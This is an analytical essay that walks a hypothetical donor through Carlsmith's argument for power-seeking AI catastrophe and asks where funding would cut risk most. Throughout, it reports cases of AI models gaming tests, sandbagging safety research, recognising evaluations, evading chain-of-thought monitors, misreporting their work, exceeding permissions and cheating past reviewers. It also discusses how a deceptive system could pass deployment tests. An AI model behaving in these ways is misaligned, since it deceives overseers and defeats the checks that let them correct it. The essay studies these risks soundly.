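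Halving the second premise moves 2,600 of the 10,000 futures from the strong group to the weak one. This prevents 257 catastrophes and adds about 96 new ones, a net reduction of 161, or 24% of the original 664. The exact figure isn't reliable, since Carlsmith gives both probabilities to the nearest five points. If his 35% were really 34%, the 15% would fall to 10%. But the calculation shows that, for any premise, the donor needs to know how much more dangerous the world is when it is true than when it is false. Multiplying the six premises' probabilities assumes no danger whenever one of the premises is false.

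Closing one route can also make another more likely, as in the earlier example of surveillance powers that could lead to dictatorship. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar tension between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted organizations would guard against some risks but could give a few people too much power.

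### How much of the risk lies outside the chain

Soares thinks the chain misses a great deal. He assigns 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version, for a total of 77%, and gets 69% from the six-premise version. He considers both totals too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because some catastrophes don't fit the premises. Like Carlsmith, he mainly has in mind systems that escape without anyone deploying them, along with other strange events that violate one premise or another.

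He and his colleagues often say that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things would be enough to cause it. This can be a claim about the whole risk or about a single step. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies it to the step at which AI systems that can do science and engineering quickly overtake people. An AI might have an advantage in speed or in mathematics, for instance, and either could be enough on its own. Suppose there are four such advantages, each with an independent 60% chance of being enough. The chance that at least one is enough is 97.4%. Ruling one out completely lowers that chance only to 93.6%, a cut of 4%. A donor who funded work against a single advantage would therefore achieve very little, even though the step is essential to the catastrophe.

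Carlsmith doubts that the cases his premises leave out account for anything close to half of the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe. If they accounted for exactly half and all of them skipped the same premise, halving that premise's probability would cut the total by 25%, a pass-through of 50%. On his view, then, the pass-through should be well above 50%. He also rejects the idea that thinking in terms of alternatives is always better. For example, the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them needs several things to happen, and anyone estimating its probability should take them one at a time. Soares agreed that some arguments depend on every step and others on any one of several alternatives, but the two still disagree about which kind this one is.

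Part of that disagreement may come from counting different things. For a single AI project to cause a catastrophe, its system must have goals that lead it to seek power, the developers must fail to correct them, the system must get access to the outside world, and it must be strong enough to win. The probability that all of these happen could be quite low. But the world has to get through every project that anyone ever starts, and a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. Ten projects with an independent 5% risk each give a total risk of about 40%. If people learn enough from each success to halve the risk of the next project, the total is less than 10%. If all ten rely on the same methods, and so fail together or not at all, the total stays at 5%.

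This affects what the donor should pay for. With ten independent projects, halving one premise at one company lowers the total from 40% to 38.5%, a relative cut of about 4%. Halving it at all ten lowers the total to 22%, and preventing five of the projects from starting has nearly the same effect. Carlsmith's premises are about the whole world. The fourth, for example, is that *some* deployed systems seek power. If a company offers to halve the chance that its own systems will do so, the donor can't count that as halving the probability of the fourth premise. She would first need to find out how many other developers would use the same method.

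### When safety is the chain

Other critics of Carlsmith's report have objected to its starting question, which is how humanity might avoid a particular catastrophe by 2070. They would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which such a catastrophe is no longer likely at all. Carlsmith thought this could make the question too broad, because it would bring in the misuse of obedient AI systems, disappointing futures in which nothing dramatic goes wrong, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a point where nobody deploys systems that would disempower humanity.

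The objection has force because a good outcome may need several things to go right. Alignment could be easy, and a dictator could use obedient AI systems to stay in power forever. Or careful companies could align their systems at a small extra cost and gradually lose their customers to rivals that didn't align theirs. In both cases Carlsmith's third premise would be false and people still wouldn't be safe.

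In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. His central argument is that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that a failure at any one of several points is enough to cause ruin. To avoid it, he argues, somebody must find a way to deploy advanced AI that keeps others from destroying the world, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organizations involved must be able to act on the solution.

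The rule for choosing a target changes if safety, rather than catastrophe, requires every condition to hold. Suppose safety requires A, which has a probability of 90%, and B, which has a probability of 30% given A. The chance of safety is then 27%.

| Change | Chance of safety | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten points to A | 30% | 3 points |
| Add ten points to B | 36% | 9 points |
| Halve the chance that A fails | 28.5% | 1.5 points |
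| Halve the chance that B fails | 58.5% | 31.5 points |

In Carlsmith's chain, halving the probability of any premise lowers the total by the same amount. Here, halving the more likely failure does 21 times as much good as halving the less likely one. When several things must all go wrong, cutting one probability by a percentage point does the most good at the least likely premise, where people are already best protected. When several things must all go right, a one-point improvement does the most good where people are worst protected, at the condition least likely to hold.

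The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of disempowerment after a major failure, so they see humanity's ability to recover as its best defence. If that defence is enough alone, raising the chance of recovery by one more percentage point is very valuable. But if people must both recover and solve alignment to be safe in the long run, the donor should spend her money on alignment unless recovery is far cheaper to improve.

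The same arithmetic applies to a choice between AI and some other risk, because humanity has to survive both. If the chances of surviving them are s₁ and s₂, the chance of surviving both is s₁ × s₂. Adding a small amount x to s₁ raises this product by x × s₂, and adding x to s₂ raises it by x × s₁. With a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving everything else, a percentage point gained against AI is worth 10% more than one gained against the other risks, which is too little to matter given the uncertainty about costs. At 80% and 99%, the difference is about 24%. But if someone gives humanity a 25% chance of surviving AI and a 95% chance of surviving everything else, a point gained against AI is worth nearly four times as much, because most of the people saved from a pandemic would die in the AI catastrophe anyway.

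### Deciding which chain applies

The two pictures can't both be complete, because if catastrophe needs all six of Carlsmith's premises, one false premise is enough to keep people safe. Soares suggests writing out both chains and trying to reconcile them. As an example of a chain for survival, he says humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research community that takes it seriously. Someone trying to be suitably unsure might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He stresses that these aren't his own numbers. If that person also accepted Carlsmith's 5% risk of catastrophe, the two probabilities would add up to less than 28% instead of 100%, so at least one of the chains must be wrong.

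Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If there is a 20% chance of survival whenever at least one condition fails, the overall chance rises from 22.5% to 38%. These other ways to survive weaken the second chain just as outside routes weaken Carlsmith's. The gain from improving any condition falls by a fifth, but the order of the conditions by gain stays the same.

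Neither picture has to apply to every premise. For each one, the donor can ask whether people would be safe if that premise alone were false, and whether they would stay safe. An alignment method that anyone can copy at no cost might do fairly well on this test, but a successful shutdown after a disaster might not, since the next developer could build another dangerous system within a year.

She can then count only the catastrophes that a project prevents for good. One project might prevent 10 of the 514, with an 80% chance that nobody misuses the aligned systems and, if nobody does, an 80% chance that careless rivals don't displace them. About 6.4 would count. Another might prevent 12 by helping governments regain control, with a 40% chance that they use the time to fix the underlying problem. In that case 4.8 would count, so the first project is better, even though the second prevents more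 catastrophes before 2070.

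## Targeting the difficulty of alignment

Most of the alignment research the donor could fund targets the third premise, that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives this premise 40%, and the superforecasters 58%. Before she puts $10 million into this research, she needs to know what makes alignment look hard and how much of the difficulty recent research could remove.

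### Why Carlsmith gives the premise 40%

Carlsmith distinguishes two standards of safety. A system meets the stricter one if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways, and he expects this to be very difficult to achieve. The third premise uses a looser standard, which covers only the inputs a system will actually receive. He finds it much harder to judge how difficult this standard is to meet.

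One worry is that developers usually reward a stand-in for what they want, because it is easier to measure. When developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, it learned to steer in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. A mistake like that is easy to correct in a weak system. But people want advanced AI partly because it finds strategies they would never have thought of, which also makes it hard to foresee how it might satisfy the stand-in without doing the job.

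Even a perfect measure of success might not be enough. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system could learn to go to green arrows instead, and nobody would notice until it was put in a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Current methods search for a system that scores well but give developers little control over why it scores well.

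Developers also don't understand the resulting AI systems very well. They choose a system's size, structure and training, then run experiments to find out what they have made. Engineers, by contrast, design a bridge part by part, using physical principles to predict how it will behave.

Experiments are an imperfect substitute for understanding because systems can behave differently in tests than elsewhere. Carlsmith describes a simulation in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast digital organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to detect, and the organisms evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their reproduction,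 which let some of them avoid deletion. These organisms couldn't plan, but a strategically aware system could work out that passing a test leads to deployment.

The damage a mistake could do makes these problems worse. Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI is more like an escaped virus than a plane crash. A crash does limited damage and engineers learn from it, but a virus or an AI like this can become harder to stop as it spreads, which leaves less room for trial and error.

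He also describes tools that might help. Developers could build narrow systems, such as one that is excellent at cancer research but poor at hacking. They could give systems short-term goals, which leave little time to benefit from gaining power. They could limit what a system can do and give it incentives to cooperate, much as a business pays a contractor but doesn't give him access to its bank account. Other AI systems could help with monitoring. Each tool has a commercial drawback, though. Companies will want AI that can run a factory for years, and a general assistant is often more convenient than a dozen specialised ones.

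He gives a 60% chance that the premise is false, partly because of these tools and partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system successfully deceives its testers. Successful deception would require a system that cares about being deployed, gains enough from it and doesn't get caught. He isn't sure how common this will be. He also thinks it's possible that training strongly against any power-seeking that developers can see would help a lot.

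### What makes this premise an attractive target

Developers can copy a training method at almost no cost, so if someone publishes one that works, every company can use it. This is an advantage over projects that make only one company's systems safer.

Better methods could also make the fourth and fifth premises less likely to hold. Even if alignment stays much harder, a partly successful method might make power-seeking rarer, and people might have some trustworthy AI systems to help them regain control after a disaster.

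But methods that make alignment harder can spread in the same way. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, some safety researchers objected to its use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written steps. According to Fortune (2026), they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

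### Unknown difficulty and a deadline

Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, but that alone isn't a good reason to avoid it. Under the earlier formula for an unknown threshold, each doubling of effort still has some chance of success. But the work has to finish before developers deploy dangerous systems.

Suppose solving alignment takes a total of between one and about a thousand times the work researchers have done so far, and each of the ten doublings in between is equally likely to be the one that completes it. If researchers double their total work every two years, they have a 30% chance of finishing within six years and a 20% chance of finishing within four. Doing 10% more total work by the deadline would add about 1.4 percentage points to either figure. Some people who expect the work to take far too long conclude that AI development should stop, which attacks a different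 premise.

The solution also has to be competitive. If safe systems cost much more or do much less, companies will be tempted to use unsafe ones, and the third premise will still be true. Carlsmith adds that methods have to keep working as AI improves. A technique that depends on a system being too weak to cause trouble will become obsolete when developers build a stronger one.

### Experiments in training misbehaviour away

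In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested it in more than 180 environments that differed from its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

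The trained model's written reasoning also showed more awareness that it was being tested. Further experiments suggested that this awareness reduced covert actions and that removing it increased them, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests. A 97% cut on a test is impressive, but the donor can't tell from it how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

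A year later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to speed up the research itself in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five automated researchers. Each team worked on one of ten problems, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The researchers read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to plan their next attempt. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

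To discourage methods that only raised scores on the benchmarks they were developed against, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks and kept another hidden. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the hidden score. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all conversations run by Petri, an automated tool that puts models in situations designed to provoke such behaviour. When the automated researchers had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over.

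Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same kinds of problem. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people tried, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people had one attempt, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy scores probably owes something to luck.

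For the donor, the cost may matter more than whether the automated researchers or the people did better. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour each to run, while the people received $150 an hour. If automated work holds up, alignment research could soon reduce the difficulty of alignment much more per million dollars than it does now, though even a significant reduction would leave some of the difficulty in place. In one comparison run on sycophancy, the best method closed 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

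The small models also fall far short of Carlsmith's APS systems. The one used for power-seeking had about three billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and a model that size probably could not plan a takeover. In a more relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on Petri's alignment audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained version Anthropic released. The winning data set contained only about 2,400 examples. This suggests that a model can help align a somewhat stronger successor, at least on problems people already know how to measure.

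Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but sometimes the automated researchers disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the scoring. They didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

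They also expect the easy problems to come first. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. That would make the deadline harder to meet even if automation kept making research cheaper.

Another approach tries to train models to get answers in the right way. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) reports on work by the start-up Goodfire, which gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe, a small program that detects patterns of activity inside a model, to penalise the pattern associated with cheating. The company says this sharply reduced the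 behaviour.

Goodfire has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones, though according to Booth it expects probes to work better on larger models. The method is attractive if models stop writing down their reasoning. But penalising one internal pattern could encourage another that the probe doesn't recognise, which would be the problem of stand-ins again.

### What happens outside the test

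OpenAI has some evidence that better test results can lead to better behaviour in use. In July 2026, after incidents involving a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model behave more safely when staff used it again. This is encouraging, but because the tests copied failures that had already happened, they can't show how a model would behave in a new kind of situation.

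Astra's release shows why progress is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

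Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose Sol seriously misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 of those cases, then raised 40 flags for Astra on the same tasks. If they still caught 80%, Astra misbehaved 50 times, half as often as Sol. If they caught only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. The detection rate would therefore have to halve to account for the whole gain. A fall that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it asked for evasion, and its other tests also found Astra better behaved. A smaller fall could still account for part of the gain.

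Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' results on safety tests with their behaviour in similar cases of real use, and all six did worse on the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models respect warnings. In 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

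A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. The success rate was 61.3% when models correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, and 22.8% when they thought they should resist malicious instructions and so had a reason to distrust the warning. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

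So a score can improve without any change in how a model treats real warnings. Suppose the models guess the purpose correctly in half of their attempts and make the opposite guess in the other half. At the success rates above, 42% of attempts would succeed. If new training raised the share of correct guesses to 90%, 57% would succeed, and failures would fall by about a quarter. A donor who saw only the scores might think the models had become more careful. The comparison covers only six models, and the real cases are only roughly similar to the tests.

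The problem may grow as models improve. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation is better at detecting tests, so a simulation that fooled one model may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore describes using three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. The audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records.

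### From a test result to the third premise

Suppose a company announces that a new training method has cut secret rule-breaking on its tests by 90%, from 20% of runs to 2%. A careless donor would cut the third premise's probability by the same proportion, from 40% to 4%, and conclude that the total risk had fallen from 5.14% to 0.51%.

She should first ask how much of the misbehaviour has merely become hidden. Suppose researchers observe the model in settings it takes for ordinary use and find that rule-breaking there has fallen from 20% to 8%. The real cut in misbehaviour is then 60%.

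Even a 60% cut in misbehaviour doesn't reduce the probability of the premise by 60%, because the donor doesn't know how far misbehaviour has to fall before developers can deal with the rest with little extra effort. Suppose that, in the futures where alignment would otherwise be much harder, a 50% cut would be enough in a tenth of them, an 85% cut in another tenth and a 90% cut in another. The remaining seven tenths require a cut of at least 99%. A real 90% cut would then make the premise false in 30% of these futures, but a 60% cut would make it false in only 10%.

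Finally, some developers may not use the method. Suppose there is a 60% chance that everyone able to build APS systems adopts it, and the donor assumes it has no benefit otherwise. The cut is now 6%, so the premise's probability falls from 40% to 37.6% and the total risk from 5.14% to 4.83%. The method then prevents about 31 of the 514 catastrophes in Carlsmith's 10,000 futures.

| Step | Result |
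|---|---|
| Fall in misbehaviour on the company's tests | 90% |
| Fall in settings the model takes for ordinary use | 60% |
| Cut in the premise if every developer adopts the method | 10% |
| Cut in the premise with a 60% chance of full adoption | 6% |

Strictly speaking, a developer who ignores a free, published method hasn't made alignment harder, so that loss belongs to the fourth premise. It belongs to the third if the method is secret or too expensive for others to use. The donor can record it under either premise if she counts it only once. Giving no credit for partial adoption may also be too harsh if the developers who refuse are minor and regulators could stop them.

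In this invented example, the discount for a fall that isn't genuine matters most. Making the whole 90% fall genuine would raise the cut in the premise from 6% to 18%, while persuading everyone to adopt the method would raise it only to 10%. If the donor thinks her own numbers would look similar, she has a good reason to fund work on finding and removing hidden misbehaviour before paying to spread a method that might only look successful.

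She should also count any benefits at the later premises. Suppose the method cuts the probability of the fourth premise by 10% in futures where the third stays true, and the probability of the fifth by 5% in futures where the fourth also stays true. Since 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.95 is 0.80, total risk would fall by about 20%, more than three times the direct effect. The benefit would be smaller if the method mostly fixed mild misalignment and didn't reduce severe misalignment.

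### How hard researchers think alignment is

The optimists' best argument is that known misalignment is far less extreme than a takeover would require. Thorstad points out that a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no obvious reason to disempower anyone. To support the argument for catastrophe, a system would have to care much too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to achieve it.

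Thorstad thinks improvements in AI make such extreme mistakes less likely. In one well-known experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring chests. That agent was very simple, and he notes that any current language model can explain why its strategy is mistaken. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

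Carlsmith's report had already questioned whether understanding what people want is enough to make a system aligned. He expects advanced systems to have this understanding, because it makes them more capable. The hard part is getting them to pursue what people want for its own sake. A model's answer about an imaginary situation is also weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and a reward to earn.

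Incidents in 2026 support part of each view. Booth reports that AI models hacked a multibillion-dollar company and interfered with government data, apparently to get higher scores on tests. These models could presumably have explained why hacking was wrong, so their understanding didn't stop them. But they weren't trying to take over the world, and Thorstad could reasonably say that cheating on a test is far from attempting that.

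Soares is among the most pessimistic researchers. He gave the alignment difficulty premise a probability of 95% in his version of Carlsmith's shorter argument. He recently commented on OpenAI's finding that Astra did worse on tasks presented as safety research than on similar tasks presented as capabilities work, usually without any sign that it had decided to. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes Soares as saying that a surprise like this shows "you have no idea what's going on in there". He concludes that developers are not one or two fixes away from being able to let AI improve itself safely, and should back off.

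Marcus Williams offers another explanation, which thezvi also quotes. He sees no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, and suggests that it found the tasks ethically doubtful but didn't want to refuse openly. This is less alarming because a dislike of certain tasks may be much easier to train away than a plan to keep future AI unsafe. He agrees that the behaviour could slow safety research whatever the reason. That matters for the hope that cheap automated researchers will solve alignment, since the donor could pay for a lot of work and get less than she expected.

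The donor can include both views in her estimate. Suppose she thinks the optimists and the pessimists are equally likely to be right. If the optimists are right, the third premise has a 10% chance of being true, and a programme would cut that chance by 40%. If the pessimists are right, the chance is 95%, and the programme would cut it by 2%. The average of the two cuts is 21%, but weighting each by how likely the premise is in that case, as with the uncertain totals earlier, gives an overall cut of 5.6%. If the programme's cut in the pessimists' case were 10% instead of 2%, the overall cut would more than double, to nearly 13%.

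## Targeting deployment decisions

A dangerous system can do little harm until somebody deploys it, so Carlsmith's fourth premise depends partly on a human choice. A donor who targets deployment decisions tries to change that choice.

The deployment premise seems easy to attack at first, because hardly anybody wants to release a product that will turn on them. Carlsmith gives the example of Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes cost it about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. If developers couldn't stop house-cleaning robots from killing people's cats, he expects that they would struggle to sell the robots, not that the robots would kill cats in large numbers. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to explain why people would deploy an AI system that is going to seek power.

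### What the decision-makers believe and count

Carlsmith starts by assuming that the system is misaligned, though the people deciding whether to deploy it may not know that. How likely they think misalignment is depends on how hard they have looked for it, how good their tests are, and how closely the tests resemble real use. It also depends on whether they have seen such failures before and whether the system is deceiving them.

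Decision-makers weigh the benefits of deploying a system against the downsides. The benefits include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and the thrill of discovery. Some of these benefits come even if the system is misaligned, since a system that will seek power next year can still earn money this year. The downsides include lost sales, lawsuits, new regulation, harm to the decision-makers' own families and, if they care about it, harm to strangers.

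Carlsmith calls this a toy model and gives no formula, but it is easy to write one. Let m be the probability the decision-makers give to misalignment. Releasing the system is worth B to them if it is aligned. If it is misaligned, release brings them b in the short run and costs them C. The expected value of release is

(1 − m)B + m(b − C).

Suppose a company puts the probability that its system is misaligned, m, at 5%. It expects to make $10 billion if the system is aligned. If the system is misaligned, it expects $4 billion of early profit followed by $100 billion in costs. The expected value of release is then $4.7 billion, and the company would hold back only if m rose above 9.4%. If it had to count $1 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, it would hold back if m were above about 1%.

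The decision also depends on the company's alternatives. If six months of retraining would give it a system it was sure of, worth $8 billion, it would wait. But if a rival would use those six months to win most of the customers, leaving only $3 billion, the company would release now, even though its beliefs about the danger are the same.

### Four risk factors

Carlsmith picks out four things that make a bad decision more likely, and each suggests something a donor could fund.

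Carlsmith starts with externalities and competition. The people who gain from a risky release bear only part of the potential harm, as with carbon emissions. Any one release may add so little danger that even someone afraid for their own life would accept it, yet many small risks add up. Competition also gives developers more to lose by waiting. He doesn't think this always ends badly. Drug companies compete too, without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have raised minimum standards.

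Liability affects this factor by raising C, and an agreement between developers affects it by making it cheaper to wait. If the rival in the example also held back for six months, waiting would be worth $8 billion again. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wants international standards partly to solve such "collective action problems". But a developer that broke the agreement would get the customers, so somebody would have to check that everyone was keeping it.

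The number of developers matters because they won't all be equally careful. Suppose five companies could each release the same kind of system, and they estimate the chance of misalignment at 3%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 20%. The average estimate, 11.6%, is above the 9.4% cut-off, but the first two companies would still release. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A licensing body could apply one estimate to all five companies.

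Nobody deploys a system that obviously doesn't work, which can protect people, but it also means that the systems to worry about are the ones that work very well. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. The chimps would take power if that got them more food. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory, but then a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins consulting its own chimps, and their help becomes very hard to refuse. A donor could pay for safer, narrow tools to do the jobs that people would be most tempted to give to a dangerous system. She could also help regulators set a standard early, before complying with it would mean giving up a cure or a billion dollars.

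If a system would gain influence by being deployed, it has a reason to behave well until then, which could mislead the people deciding whether to deploy it. Better tests and outside evaluators are the natural response. The company in the example starts with m at 5%. If a test catches 80% of misaligned systems and wrongly fails 10% of aligned ones, a failure would raise m to about 30%, and the company would hold back. But if a deceptive system could cut the catch rate to 20%, a pass would lower m only to about 4.5%. The company would have learned almost nothing, though it might feel reassured.

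Even a good test won't change a company's decision to release if the company expects to bear too little of the harm. If this company expected to bear only $20 billion of it, it would release at any m below 38%, so it would go ahead even after a failed test. Funding only the test would then waste money. Funding only liability might too, if the company still believed its system was safe. The donor should find out which of the two is missing before she funds either.

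### When one reckless developer is enough

A single developer can make the fourth premise true. If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of deploying recklessly, the chance that none does is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one does is about 89%.

| Change | Chance of at least one | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – |
| Make one developer perfectly safe | 86.6% | 3% |
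| Make five perfectly safe | 67.2% | 25% |
| Halve the chance at all ten | 65.1% | 27% |
| Make nine perfectly safe | 20.0% | 78% |

Making half the developers perfectly safe removes only a quarter of the probability. Making the first one safe lowers it by less than three percentage points, while making the last one safe lowers it by twenty. Unlike most of what the donor could fund, this work therefore gets more valuable as it nears completion, and a programme that runs out of money after three companies will have achieved very little.

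A law's effect also depends on the number of developers. Halving every developer's chance cuts the total chance by 44% with three developers, 27% with ten and 11% with twenty. With twenty developers, a law would have to lower each one's chance by about 69% to cut the total by 27%. Controls on deployment may therefore take the least effort while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems.

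Real developers differ in how likely they are to deploy recklessly, and the ones who are easiest to reach may matter least. If nine developers each have an independent 5% chance of a reckless deployment and a tenth has an 80% chance, the chance of at least one is 87%. Persuading all nine careful developers to halve their chances cuts that total by 4% in relative terms, while persuading the reckless one to halve its chance cuts it by 29%. A donor could reasonably pay seven times as much for the second, and might have to, since the reckless developer is likely to be harder to reach.

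These examples assume that the developers fail independently. Carlsmith notes that safety can be correlated between developers even if they don't coordinate. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, fixing it would help all of them, so one grant could be enough where independent failures would need ten.

A reckless deployment need not do a trillion dollars of damage, so the 89% isn't an estimate of the fourth premise. If ten independent developers each had about a 10% chance of causing a failure on that scale, the chance of at least one such failure would match Carlsmith's 65%. Halving each developer's chance would cut the premise's probability by 38% and lower the total risk from 5.14% to about 3.2%, while halving it at just one developer would cut the premise's probability by only 3%.

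### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but dropped the plan at the end of September because of its own test results. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

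Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes that trade-off. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a job, which helped users. But it would also carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

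For the donor, this is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release at a leading company, even under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about the cases that worry Carlsmith. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved where its testers could see it, and an assistant that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a risk, so withholding it was at least partly in the company's commercial interest. A company would find it much harder to give up a system that passed every test and was worth billions.

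The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public, and that the two companies are competing intensely for business customers.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than version 6.1, which OpenAI scrapped. But OpenAI had cited poor reporting as a reason to hold back 6.1, and it released 6.2 even though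 that model omitted known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. His argument holds up because OpenAI's caution doesn't restrain other developers, and the company could decide differently next time.

### Company policies and laws

A company can easily take back a safety promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The toy model predicts this change, because waiting puts a company further behind when its rivals don't wait too. The change would have undone the work of a donor who had spent years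 and money persuading Anthropic to adopt the old pledge.

The remaining policies tend to set conditions on a release instead of forbidding it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new security flaws on its own and turn them into working attacks on many systems, even well-defended ones. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and then released the model. The safety of that release depends on those safeguards, which OpenAI both designs and judges.

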